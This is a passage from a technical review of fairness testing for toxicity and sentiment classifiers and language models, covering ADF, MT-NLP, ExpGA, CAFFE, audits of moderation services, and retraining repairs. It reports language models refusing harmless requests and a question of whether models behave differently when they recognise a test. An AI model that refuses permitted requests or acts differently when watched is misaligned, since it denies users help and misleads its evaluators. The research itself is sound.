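Nor were the other nine candidates much better, since they included "Nazis" as well as "Muslims" and "Catholics", which are sensitive tokens for religion.

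On average, only about three words differed between a sample and its original, but a single bad replacement is enough to spoil a comment.

A tester can prevent the worst cases by locking every word on all the sensitive lists during the search, not only the words for the attribute being tested. The lock should cover plurals and related forms, because a list with only "Jewish" would still let the search change "Jews". A current language model could suggest replacements that fit the sentence, and a person could read one edited text from each seed before the second phase makes more versions of it.

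### Does retraining on the failures help?

Zhang and colleagues took a random 5% of the discriminatory samples that ADF had made from the training comments, added them to the training data and retrained each network. They did this five times and averaged the results. To measure the improvement, they ran ADF separately on the test comments, which gave about 156,000 new discriminatory samples per test. The original network failed on all of these, but after retraining it no longer failed on an average of 60.2% of them. The best result was 72.4%, for country in the Wikipedia LSTM, and the worst was 40.4%, for religion in the Jigsaw GRU.

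This is evidence of improvement, since the test samples came from different comments. But the old network had failed on all of them, and many probably scored near its threshold. Almost any change to the network would move some of those scores and remove some failures. A useful control would be to retrain the network on the original data with a different random start and count how many failures disappear. If 20% did, only the improvement beyond 20% would be due to the added samples.

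The test also cannot show whether the retrained network has new failures. To find them, the tester has to run the search again on that network. Fan and colleagues retrained with ExpGA, their search tool, and then searched again. When they swapped country words in short film reviews, the share of tested texts that failed fell from 5.40% to 0.31%, and the tool found only 18 failures in nearly three hours.

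Zhang and colleagues compared their retraining with certified training, which needs no search for failures. Certified training calculates an upper limit on how much a given set of word changes could alter the output, and adjusts the network to keep that limit low. It removed 61.0% of the discriminatory samples on average, about the same as retraining, and did better than retraining in nine of the 16 tests. So a developer who only wants to repair a network of this kind may not need to search for failures. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing also measures the bias of the original model, though the unedited seeds already do that.

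The variety of the failures seems to matter more than their number. In the two cases where Zhang and colleagues compared versions of ADF, the more thorough version found failures starting from about twice as many seeds. Retraining on its samples removed 67.5% of failures instead of 64.2% in one case, and 62.0% instead of 56.6% in the other. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that retraining on a thousand variations of one comment helps little more than retraining on a few.

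### MT-NLP

*Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) uses a simpler method that needs no gradients. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where it is used when nobody knows the correct output for an input but testers know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. The swap test is one example, because it requires two texts to get the same label without specifying which label. Ma, Wang and Liu applied their tool, which other researchers call MT-NLP, to popular commercial language-processing models and found thousands of inputs that revealed unfair treatment.

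MT-NLP uses a knowledge graph to find words for people, then makes two kinds of edit. Eaton, Ko and Tang (2021), who implemented the method themselves, describe both in *FairnessNLP*. An analogy edit replaces a word with its counterpart, such as "actress" with "actor". An active edit adds a group word, so that "person" becomes "female person". The classifier fails the test if it labels the edited text differently from the original.

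The active edit lets a tester start from texts that name no group. A comment about "my neighbour" can become one about "my Muslim neighbour" and one about "my Christian neighbour". The tester should compare these two with each other, because comparing either with the original would mix the effect of the religion with the effect of mentioning religion at all. Added words can also produce phrases like "female person", which sound odd enough to affect the label by themselves. Asyrofi and colleagues warn that a classifier may change its prediction because an edited text is not fluent, rather than because of bias.

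The BiasFinder paper also compares its tool with MT-NLP in a test for gender bias. On film reviews, MT-NLP found 4,530 failures across five sentiment classifiers and BiasFinder found 42,349. Part of the difference comes from how failures were counted. BiasFinder made about 51 versions of each text and compared the male versions with the female ones. If the versions were split about evenly between male and female, that gives roughly 650 pairs per text. MT-NLP made about three versions per text, which gives at most three pairs. One text that a classifier treats inconsistently could therefore add hundreds of failures to BiasFinder's total but only two or three to MT-NLP's.

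MT-NLP does not use the classifier's predictions to choose its next edit. This keeps the method simple, but many of the texts it tests do not fail. In its published results for gender in film reviews, 1,111 of 174,183 texts failed for one classifier (0.64%) and 1,322 for another (0.76%).

### ExpGA's genetic search

ExpGA, by Fan and colleagues, uses the classifier's probabilities to guide the search. It begins with seeds in which the sensitive token matters to the classifier, and then applies a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly keeps the most promising candidates, mixes them and makes small random changes. For each seed it works as follows:

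1. It makes 20 copies, replacing a different non-sensitive word in each with a similar one. Together with the seed, they form a population of 21 texts.
2. It gives each text a fitness value, the difference in the classifier's probability between two versions with opposite sensitive words, such as "actor" and "actress".
3. It draws a new population at random, with fitter texts more likely to be chosen.
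4. It exchanges passages between some pairs of texts. All of them come from the same review, so the sentences still fit together.
5. It replaces each non-sensitive word with a similar one with a probability of 5%.
6. It checks every text for a label flip and repeats steps 2 to 5, for 20 rounds in all.

If three texts have fitness values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35, their chances of being picked in each draw are 10%, 20% and 70%. Over several rounds, the population fills with texts in which the sensitive word makes a large difference. Fitness does not depend on the classification threshold. A pair scoring 0.55 and 0.90 is much fitter than one scoring 0.49 and 0.52, though at a threshold of 0.5 only the second pair receives two different labels.

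Fan and colleagues drew 1,000 reviews from each of their two collections of film reviews, IMDB (long reviews) and SST (short ones). The classifiers sorted them into positive and negative. For country, the results were:

| Reviews | Classifier | Texts tested | Failures | Success rate | Seconds per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 24,405 | 357 | 1.46% | 118.8 |
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 17,245 | 257 | 1.49% | 46.8 |
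| SST | Convolutional network | 4,669 | 252 | 5.40% | 4.8 |
| SST | Logistic regression | 4,932 | 234 | 4.74% | 4.9 |

ExpGA's success rate, the share of tested texts that failed, is much lower than ADF's 92% for country in the Wikipedia LSTM. This does not mean that ExpGA is a worse tool or that the film classifiers are fairer, because ADF's figure comes only from texts near known failures, and ADF tries up to 159 other countries on each. ExpGA tries one pair of sensitive words. A country has no opposite the way "actor" does, so the result depends on which two countries the program happens to compare.

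Long reviews slow the search down. Finding the 357 failures in the first row took almost 12 hours, partly because every round has more words to process. Each word in a long review also tends to affect the classifier's prediction less, so changing one country name will rarely change the prediction from positive to negative.

For gender in IMDB reviews, 5.60% of the texts that ExpGA tested on a convolutional network failed, compared with 0.64% for MT-NLP. The difference was smaller with logistic regression, at 1.66% against 0.76%. Fan and colleagues took MT-NLP's figures from its paper because its code was not available, so the two tools were tested on separately trained classifiers and probably on different computers.

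ExpGA can also change a review a great deal. With a 5% chance of replacement in each of 20 rounds, an ordinary word has about a 64% chance of being replaced at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A text from the last round may therefore keep only about a third of the original review's ordinary words. The comparison may still be fair, since both versions in the pair contain the same replacements, but neither is much like anything a reviewer wrote. A tester could limit this by rejecting texts with too many replacements, for example more than three.

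### Models reached only through an interface

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that accepts a text and returns an answer. Whether a search method works there depends on what information it needs from the model. ADF needs gradients, which can't be calculated without the network's weights. A tester can use it on a model with downloadable weights or on a filter built in-house, but not on a closed commercial service. MT-NLP needs only labels. ExpGA needs probabilities, which some services do not return. If the interface returns only a label, every text has a fitness of 0 or 1, and the search has no guidance until it finds a failure.

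Later methods try to guide the search without access to the model's internals. *MAFT* (2024) keeps ADF's two phases but estimates the gradients. The basic idea is to change one input value slightly, run the model again and see how much the output moves:

gradient ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x)) ÷ h, for a small change h.

Estimating a gradient by changing one input value at a time is practical for a table with 13 columns. An 81-word comment with 50 numbers per word has 4,050 input values, so a single gradient would need more than 4,000 runs. Also, a public interface accepts words, not vectors, and no word corresponds to a slight change in the vector for "Muslim". Deleting each word in turn and recording the change in score is a rougher substitute that needs only 81 runs.

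Other work aims for more natural test cases, meaning ones that look like they could occur. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that methods with full access to the model being tested, including ADF, often fail to produce natural examples. LIMI, from *Latent Imitator* (2023), does not need full access. It tries to find more natural cases by searching with the help of a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce data that resemble real examples.

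*Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots with a fixed set of six rewordings instead of a guided search. For example, a question comparing two groups may be presented as purely hypothetical, or name the groups in the opposite order. A language model checks that the meaning has stayed the same. Some chatbots that refused the plain question or answered it neutrally gave a biased answer to a reworded one. Testers need only the chatbot's replies, but the questions invite stereotypes, so the results are weak evidence of how a comment filter treats ordinary text.

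| Method | What it needs from the model | Usable through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Random editing | Labels | Yes |
| MT-NLP | Labels | Yes |
| ExpGA | Probabilities | Only if the service returns them |
| ADF | Gradients | No |
| *MAFT* | Outputs for many slightly changed inputs | Yes for tables, hard for text |
| Salimian and colleagues' rewordings | Written replies | Yes |

Random editing is a sensible first choice for a closed comment filter because it needs only the filter's labels, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it produced failures about as quickly as ADF. Its main drawback is the number of runs. A tester who has 200 seeds that name a religion, with four alternatives for each, and makes ten edits of every seed would need 200 × 11 × 5 = 11,000 runs, since each seed and its ten edits must be run in five versions. By comparison, ADF's second phase makes up to 1,000 edited texts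 around a single failure, and each may need many swaps.

A language model can propose the edits if told to keep the meaning and leave all names of groups unchanged. The tester should run each failing pair a second time, since some services give different answers to the same text. A report of the search might read (with invented figures): "Of 200 seeds, 9 flipped unedited. Another 14 flipped in at least one of ten edited versions, and a reviewer accepted the edits in 11 of these." The 9 seeds that flipped unedited, or 4.5%, belong with the failure rates. The 11 with accepted edits are examples for diagnosis and retraining, and the tester should keep only one or two edited texts from each.

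## What the tests have found in moderation filters, sentiment classifiers and language models

The main tests of commercial filters and language models swap the group in templates or real texts without first searching for edits that cause failures, so their rates are more comparable to the flip rates of unedited seeds than to the counts from a tool like ADF.

### Early results

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a set of simple checks for language software. One of them tests fairness with sentences such as "I am a black woman". Sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon passed by labelling every such sentence neutral. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled the sentences negative whenever the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", but positive for words such as "Asian" and "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues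 warned that the commercial classifiers might still be unfair, since the test was so easy.

Classifiers can fail on longer texts too. In the BiasFinder study, Asyrofi and colleagues found that replacing a person's name with one from another country could change the label of a whole film review.

For its 2022 report *Bias in Algorithms*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights trained classifiers to detect offensive comments in English, German and Italian. Words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "Jew" often made the classifiers rate a text as considerably more offensive.

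### Five commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues audited Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Jigsaw's Perspective. They sent the services about five million queries between March and August 2024.

For the swap test they chose 34 words for eight marginalized groups and matched each with a word for a majority group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian" and "gay" with "straight". They made 25,738 pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates, which average five words, and 9,190 from HateXplain, a collection of real posts that average 20. One template produced these scores, averaged over the five services:

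| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.06 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| Being Jewish is fun | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Being Female is fun | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Being Latinx is fun | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | −0.09 |
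| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | −0.12 |

Across all the pairs, LGBTQIA+ people fared worst. Words for them raised the score in every service and both sets of texts. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, and the broader label "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. Amazon's filter had the strongest bias of any service, against Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless texts. Words for women and Black people raised scores slightly overall, but not in the template above. Words for Latin American people mostly lowered scores. OpenAI's service was the least biased.

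The template results are more reliable than those from real posts. People labelled 97% of the 4,140 real posts about Muslims as hateful, which leaves only about 120 harmless ones. There were 45 pairs from real posts for Latin American people and 31 for disabled people, and the templates did not cover disability.

Some pairs also compare unlike things. The list matches "Arabic" with "Christian", and "trans" with "straight", although "trans" describes gender identity and "straight" describes sexual orientation. One real post claims that Jews run the government. Replacing "Jews" with "Christians" removes an antisemitic conspiracy theory, so the two texts need not get the same score. Hartmann and colleagues reported toxic and harmless texts separately, which keeps most such pairs out of the results for harmless texts.

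Google's filter often raised false alarms on harmless texts about Muslims, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms, but "Islam" was on their own swap list. The filter may instead have reacted to any mention of religion. Google's service scores several categories separately, including "Religion & belief", and the audit used the highest score among the categories that best fitted each dataset. If the audit counted the religion category, texts about Muslims and Christians would both score high, and swapping one group for the other would not reveal the problem.

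Group statistics from the same audit show how often Google's filter flagged harmless statements about Jews. It labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews as toxic, although only half were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Two of the researchers read a 5% sample of the filters' false alarms to find out why they occurred, using SHAP values to see how much each word had contributed. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false alarms, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's.

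Perspective raised few false alarms partly because it flagged so little. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, many of which contain no slurs. Its scores still separated hateful from harmless statements fairly well, with a random hateful statement scoring higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more hateful statements, but might also have revealed more differences between groups.

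These figures describe the services in 2024, and the Google and OpenAI models dated from 2023. Jigsaw will keep Perspective API running until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another service. A website that switches to another classifier will need to choose a new threshold and repeat the swap test.

### Language models that label hate speech

Many researchers and websites now label texts with a general-purpose language model instead of training a classifier. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four such models in September 2026. Each model labelled 421 HateCheck templates in seven versions, about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four scored above 95% on the usual standard, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed.

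The 325 hateful templates gave these results:

| Model | Templates with a flip | 95% interval | Extra misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 7.4% to 13.8% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 3.7% to 8.9% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 0.6% to 3.7% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.0% to 2.2% | No clear difference |

The last column compares the miss rate for women with the average for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for hate against immigrants than for hate against the other groups. For example, it treated one claim, that letting more immigrants into government would ruin the country, as political comment. No model had a clearly higher miss rate for hate against Muslims, Black people, gay people, trans people or disabled people.

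Most of the apparent differences between groups on harmless texts came from the texts themselves. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false alarms on texts about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such texts for only some groups. On templates with a version for every group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), so comparing only the overall false positive rates would greatly overestimate the effect of the group's name.

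Sending uncertain cases to a person would not be a good way for a website to catch MiniMax's errors, because the model reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of them. The models were also no less confident when wrong about women than when wrong about other groups.

All four models come from Chinese companies, and the test used short English templates, so the rates may not apply to other models or to ordinary posts.

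### Sentiment labels from small language models

*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, 2025) tested three models small enough for many organisations to run on their own computers. Each model classified the sentiment of 100 texts, first unchanged and then with each of 21 demographic terms added, which made 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. Along with each text, the model received four similar comments that a search program had retrieved from a collection of online discussions.

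The label changed in 18.0% of pairs for Mistral-7B, 30.2% for Llama-3.2-3B and 33.0% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B. Terms for race caused the most changes (47% to 50%), followed by terms for sexual orientation, gender and age. In 28.5% of pairs, adding the term also changed how many of the four retrieved comments were toxic.

These rates are not directly comparable with those for hate speech. As with MT-NLP's active edits, comparing a text with and without an added term mixes the effect of naming the group with the effect of adding words, and the study has no control substitution to separate the two. The large share for race also depends partly on how many of the listed terms are racial. If ten of the 21 were, they would cause 48% of the changes even if every term were equally disruptive.

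Oliveira and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the retrieved comments, because the four attributes ranked in the same order in the retrieval results as in the final labels. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since the model itself might be sensitive to the same terms. Rerunning the pairs with the same four comments for both texts would separate the two causes.

### What changes when the classifier is a prompted model

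**A language model's answers can vary between runs.** A conventional classifier gives the same score each time it reads a text, but a language model usually picks each word partly at random. Even with the randomness setting, called "temperature", at zero, software and hardware can cause differences, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies.

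Random variation produces flips even if the model is unbiased. Suppose it labels a seed toxic in a share p of runs and the counterfactual text in a share q. If the tester runs each text once, the chance of a flip is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If a model gives each of two texts a positive label in 90% of runs and a negative label in the rest, it treats them alike, but comparing one run of each will still show different labels 18% of the time. Running each text several times and comparing the shares of positive labels avoids this error.

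**The wording of the prompt matters.** In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt only reduced Hy4's excess misses for women from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's output gave their absence from the list as the reason for 13 new misses. A website that adds its policy to a prompt should therefore test every group again, including those the policy leaves out.

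The kind of task can affect results more than chance does. Vladimirova and colleagues measured rates of stereotypical keywords from 4% to 23% across writing tasks, but only from 9.4% to 12.5% when they changed nothing except the random seed. Even so, if the pass mark were, say, 10%, the seed alone could determine whether a model passed.

**Refusals should be counted separately.** Many language models refuse requests that seem harmful, so a model asked to label an offensive comment may decline to answer. Vladimirova and colleagues criticize audits that discard refusals as missing data, because this can hide unequal treatment.

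Suppose a site asks a model to label 1,000 harmless comments, each in two versions, one about Muslims and one about Christians. The model refuses to label 80 of the Muslim versions and calls 28 of the other 920 toxic. It refuses to label 20 of the Christian versions and calls 29 of the other 980 toxic. Among the comments it labelled, it called 3.0% toxic for both religions. But if the site hides the comments the model refused to label as well as those it called toxic, it hides 108 comments about Muslims and 49 about Christians.

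In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked language models to write harmful content about different groups. Refusal rates varied with gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion, so the safeguards protected some groups better than others.

Refusing harmless requests is also a problem, because it denies people ordinary information about a group. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of the prompts in BOLD, a set of harmless prompts. The stated reason for one refusal was that an answer might seem discriminatory. Some of the apparent differences in refusal rates between groups arose because certain groups appear more often in toxic prompts. After adjusting for this, the gaps were at most 1.16% for Llama-3-8B and 2.16% for Teuken, a multilingual European model.

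A model can also treat users differently without refusing anyone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B 30 requests for career advice, each in eight versions that varied the user's age (younger or older), gender (male or female) and origin (US-born or immigrant). Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 used significantly more cautious words, such as "might" and "could", when advising younger men, and LLaMA's tone varied among several groups.

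Separate classifiers also check chatbots' inputs and outputs for harmful content. OpenAI's moderation service does this for ChatGPT, so its comparatively good result in the 2024 audit is direct evidence about one of these classifiers. Studies of refusals are only indirect evidence about them, because a refusal may come from the chatbot itself.

### CAFFE and the problem of comparing written answers

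If a model returns a label, the tester can check whether two labels match. If it returns a paragraph, the tester needs a way to decide whether two paragraphs are similar enough. CAFFE, the testing framework of Parziale and colleagues, does this as follows:

1. The tester records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's version and settings, and the similarity that two answers must reach.
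2. CAFFE has GPT-4o mini write pairs of prompts about each of its 1,508 stereotypes.
3. The tester sends both prompts of each pair to the model and saves the answers.
4. CAFFE calculates how similar the two answers are.
5. The pair passes if the similarity is at least the required value, and fails otherwise.
6. CAFFE reports the failures for each kind of bias.

In their worked example, GPT-4o mini receives two prompts with no earlier conversation. One asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the other asks the same about straight men. The answers must have a similarity of at least 0.7, but they fall short, so the pair fails.

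For the main experiment, Parziale and colleagues raised the requirement to 0.9. They measured similarity with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compares texts by the words they contain and the words that tend to occur with those. CAFFE wrote 12 pairs per stereotype for each of three tasks, or 54,288 pairs in all. The following shares failed:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
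| Answering questions | 71.3% | 84.7% | 91.8% |
| Classifying sentiment | 87.1% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Detecting toxicity | 98.7% | 98.0% | 93.9% |

For questions, GPT-4o mini failed on 88.2% of pairs about religion, 68.2% about race and 40.3% about nationality. For toxicity, it failed on about 99% of pairs in all three categories.

A model could fail even if it said that both texts are harmless, because it explained why in different words. It might even fail because each answer names the group in its own prompt. These rates therefore don't measure how often the label flipped, and the 98.7% for toxicity does not mean that GPT-4o mini changed its verdict in almost every pair.

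The result also depends heavily on the measure of similarity. With the same required similarity of 0.9, LLaMA-2 failed on 92.6% of a sample of 10,858 pairs according to LSA, but on fewer than 10% according to a measure based on BERT. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 75.1% and at most 6.3%. Parziale and colleagues chose LSA because it found the most failures, but they did not check against human judgements whether all those failures were biased answers. They acknowledge that two different answers can both be appropriate, and leave it to the tester to decide whether a failure is unfair.

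Parziale and colleagues also compared their results for LLaMA-2 with published ones from METAL, an earlier testing framework. METAL's failure rates were about 32% for toxicity, 68% for sentiment and 92% for questions. CAFFE's were about 62 percentage points higher for toxicity, about 31 points higher for sentiment and almost the same for questions. The researchers conclude that CAFFE finds subtle unfairness that METAL misses. But the two frameworks used different prompts, and a stricter definition of failure would raise the rate for any model.

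A better comparison would first measure how much the answers vary without a swap. The tester can replace the names of groups in all the answers with the same placeholder, and then calculate

effect of the swap = average similarity of two answers to the same prompt − average similarity of answers to the two prompts in a pair.

Suppose two answers to the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.84, and answers to two prompts that differ only in the group they name have an average similarity of 0.79. If the test requires a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of answers of either kind would probably fail. Only the 0.05 difference between the averages is evidence that the group affects the answers, and someone still has to read them to judge whether the difference is unfair.

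### A procedure for prompted classifiers

For a language model that works as a filter, a tester can keep CAFFE's careful record of the conditions but compare labels instead of paragraphs:

1. Record the model's exact version, the date, the settings and the full prompt.
2. Send each text in a new conversation, so that the answer to one text cannot influence the answer to the next.
3. Ask for one label from a fixed list, in a separate field from any explanation. Oliveira and colleagues had to extract labels from free text by finding the first "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "mixed", which would misread "not positive".
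4. Run every text at least five times and calculate the share of runs with each label.
5. Count refusals and unreadable answers as separate outcomes, and work out what the website would do with each.
6. Repeat the test with at least three wordings of the instruction, one of which includes the site's own policy.
7. Run the control substitutions under the same conditions.
8. Read the explanations for pairs that flip. They may not reveal how the model reached its answer, but they can show that it states different rules for different groups.

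Testing 200 seeds, each with four counterfactual texts and one control, takes 200 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 18,000 runs if every text is run five times with each of three wordings. If that is too many, a tester could run everything once and repeat only a random sample to estimate the variation.

### Whether models recognise the tests

A model that recognised a bias test might answer more carefully than it does in ordinary use. Two studies described earlier bear on this, but neither shows that a model recognised a paired test and changed its behaviour because of it. The rewordings in *Seeing Is Locating* gave no sign that GPT-6 Luna's answers depended on a test's published wording. Some chatbots gave Salimian and colleagues biased answers only after a question was reworded. These chatbots may have recognised the plain question as a test, or they may have reacted to how offensive it was.

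A model is less likely to recognise two texts as a pair if they are sent in separate conversations, but it may still recognise a published template from its training data. Hy4 may have recognised HateCheck's templates, which have been public since 2021, but it still missed hate against women. A tester can check for this by writing new templates of the same kind and comparing their flip rates with those of the published ones.

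### How the findings compare

| Study | Models | Test | Main result | Groups or attributes most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Five moderation services, 2024 | 34 words, 34,928 pairs | "Gay" scores 0.24 higher than its majority counterpart | LGBTQIA+ people; Muslims and Jews with Amazon |
| *Same Sentence, Different Construct* | Four language models, 2026 | Seven groups, 421 templates | 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful templates flip | Women; immigrants with Hy4 |
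| Oliveira and colleagues | Three small language models, 2025 | 21 terms, 2,100 pairs | 18% to 33% of sentiment labels change | Race |
| Parziale and colleagues | Three older language models, 2025 | 1,508 stereotypes, 54,288 pairs | 71% to 99% of pairs fall below a similarity of 0.9 | Religion, for GPT-4o mini's answers to questions |

The most consistent finding is that words for gay people raise the scores of harmless texts. Garg and colleagues found this in 2018, the EU agency found it in 2022, and Hartmann and colleagues found it in commercial services in 2024. "Muslim" and "Jewish" also tend to score higher than "Christian", although the difference varies between services and is sometimes small.

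The results for race are less consistent. Racial terms caused the most changes in the sentiment test, but in the audit of commercial services, words for Black people had only a small effect and words for Asian and Latin American people often lowered the score. Both results could be right, because the sentiment test compared a racial term with no term at all, while the audit compared it with "white".

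The results for women seem to conflict. The commercial services moderated texts about women more accurately than those about any other group, while Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hate against women most often. This may be because the tasks differ. A toxicity filter can flag "I really can't stand women like you" because it is rude, whoever it is about. To count as hate speech, the sentence must also attack women as a group, and Hy4 and DeepSeek often classified such sentences as not hateful.

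Newer models do not always have smaller gaps. HateCheck gives the closest comparison over time. In 2021, classifiers based on BERT made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. In 2026, Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful templates about women and about 1% on average for the other groups. Hy4 made few errors overall, but its relative gap was much wider than that of the BERT classifiers. MiniMax, tested in the same week as Hy4, missed only two hateful texts about women.

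A model's size doesn't reliably predict how often its labels change either. In the sentiment test, the largest model changed its labels most often and the middle-sized one least often. Current models differ enough that a website should test the exact version it plans to use, with its own prompt.

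## Repairing the classifier and testing it again

A developer whose classifier fails the test can retrain it to rely less on the names of groups. Garg and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Two almost removed the differences caused by swapping the words used in the retraining, but none reduced them much for other words.

### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Blindness replaces every listed word with the same placeholder before the text reaches the classifier. "Some people are Muslim" and "Some people are Jewish" both become "Some people are IDENTITY", so they must get the same score. The placeholder shows that the text names a group but not which one, so the classifier cannot distinguish "black power" from "white power". Unlisted words associated with a group, such as "mosque", can still affect the score.

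Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with identity words swapped, and gives each copy the same label as its original. If "Muslim" occurs mostly in toxic comments, adding the same comments with "Christian" makes the choice of word less useful for predicting toxicity. But the label stays the same even when the swap should change it, so if "That's so gay" is labeled toxic, "That's so straight" would be too.

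Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. A logit is the number that the network calculates just before it produces a score. If g(x) is the logit, the score is f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g(x))), so a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Training then minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ (average of |g(x) − g(x′)| over x′ in Φ(x)).

J is the ordinary loss, which is large when the score f(x) is far from the true label y. The second sum penalizes the classifier for giving different logits to a comment and its counterfactual texts. To save computation, Garg and colleagues drew one random counterfactual text per comment instead of averaging over all the comment's counterfactual texts.

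The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the original model, "Some people are gay" scored 0.98 and "Some people are straight" scored 0.02, which correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9. The difference is 7.8, so the penalty for this pair is 0.39 at λ = 0.05 and 39 at λ = 5. The ordinary loss for scoring the harmless sentence about gay people at 0.98 is about 3.9. The penalty is therefore about a tenth of the ordinary loss at λ = 0.05 and about ten times the ordinary loss at λ = 5.

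A network can also avoid the penalty by giving every text the same score. The ordinary loss discourages this, but less effectively as λ grows.

Google offers logit pairing in its TensorFlow library. *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* advises against the method where the name of a group legitimately changes the answer. It also warns that pairing may affect how well the classifier works for particular groups, and recommends checking this separately.

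### Words that the repair never saw

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of words, on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used the 35 training words for the repairs and added the 12 held-out words and three two-word phrases for the evaluation. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results.

The networks could still learn about the held-out words from the ordinary training comments, because only the repairs left those words out.

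The table gives the counterfactual token fairness gaps on short harmless comments from the private forum. The last two columns give the average difference between two groups in the true positive rate (the share of toxic comments caught) and the true negative rate (the share of harmless comments passed).

| Model | Gap, training words | Gap, held-out words | Difference in toxic comments caught | Difference in harmless comments passed |
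|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

At λ = 5, pairing reduced the gap by 99% for the training words but by only 16% for the held-out words. A tester who reused the training words would conclude that the bias had almost disappeared, so a repaired model needs to be tested on held-out words.

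Even the 16% is uncertain. The held-out gap does not fall steadily as λ rises, and a version that paired only harmless comments had a gap of 0.095, slightly larger than the original's. Garg and colleagues divided the words at random only once and gave no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The networks' word vectors suggest why the repair did not carry over. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. At λ = 5, the average similarity between group words was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the original model. Pairing had made the words nearly interchangeable, but the penalty did not require the vectors of unlisted words to move as well.

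The scores for individual sentences reveal another problem. The table shows how each model scored "Some people are ..." with five different endings, of which only "Christian" was a held-out word:

| Model | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
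| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

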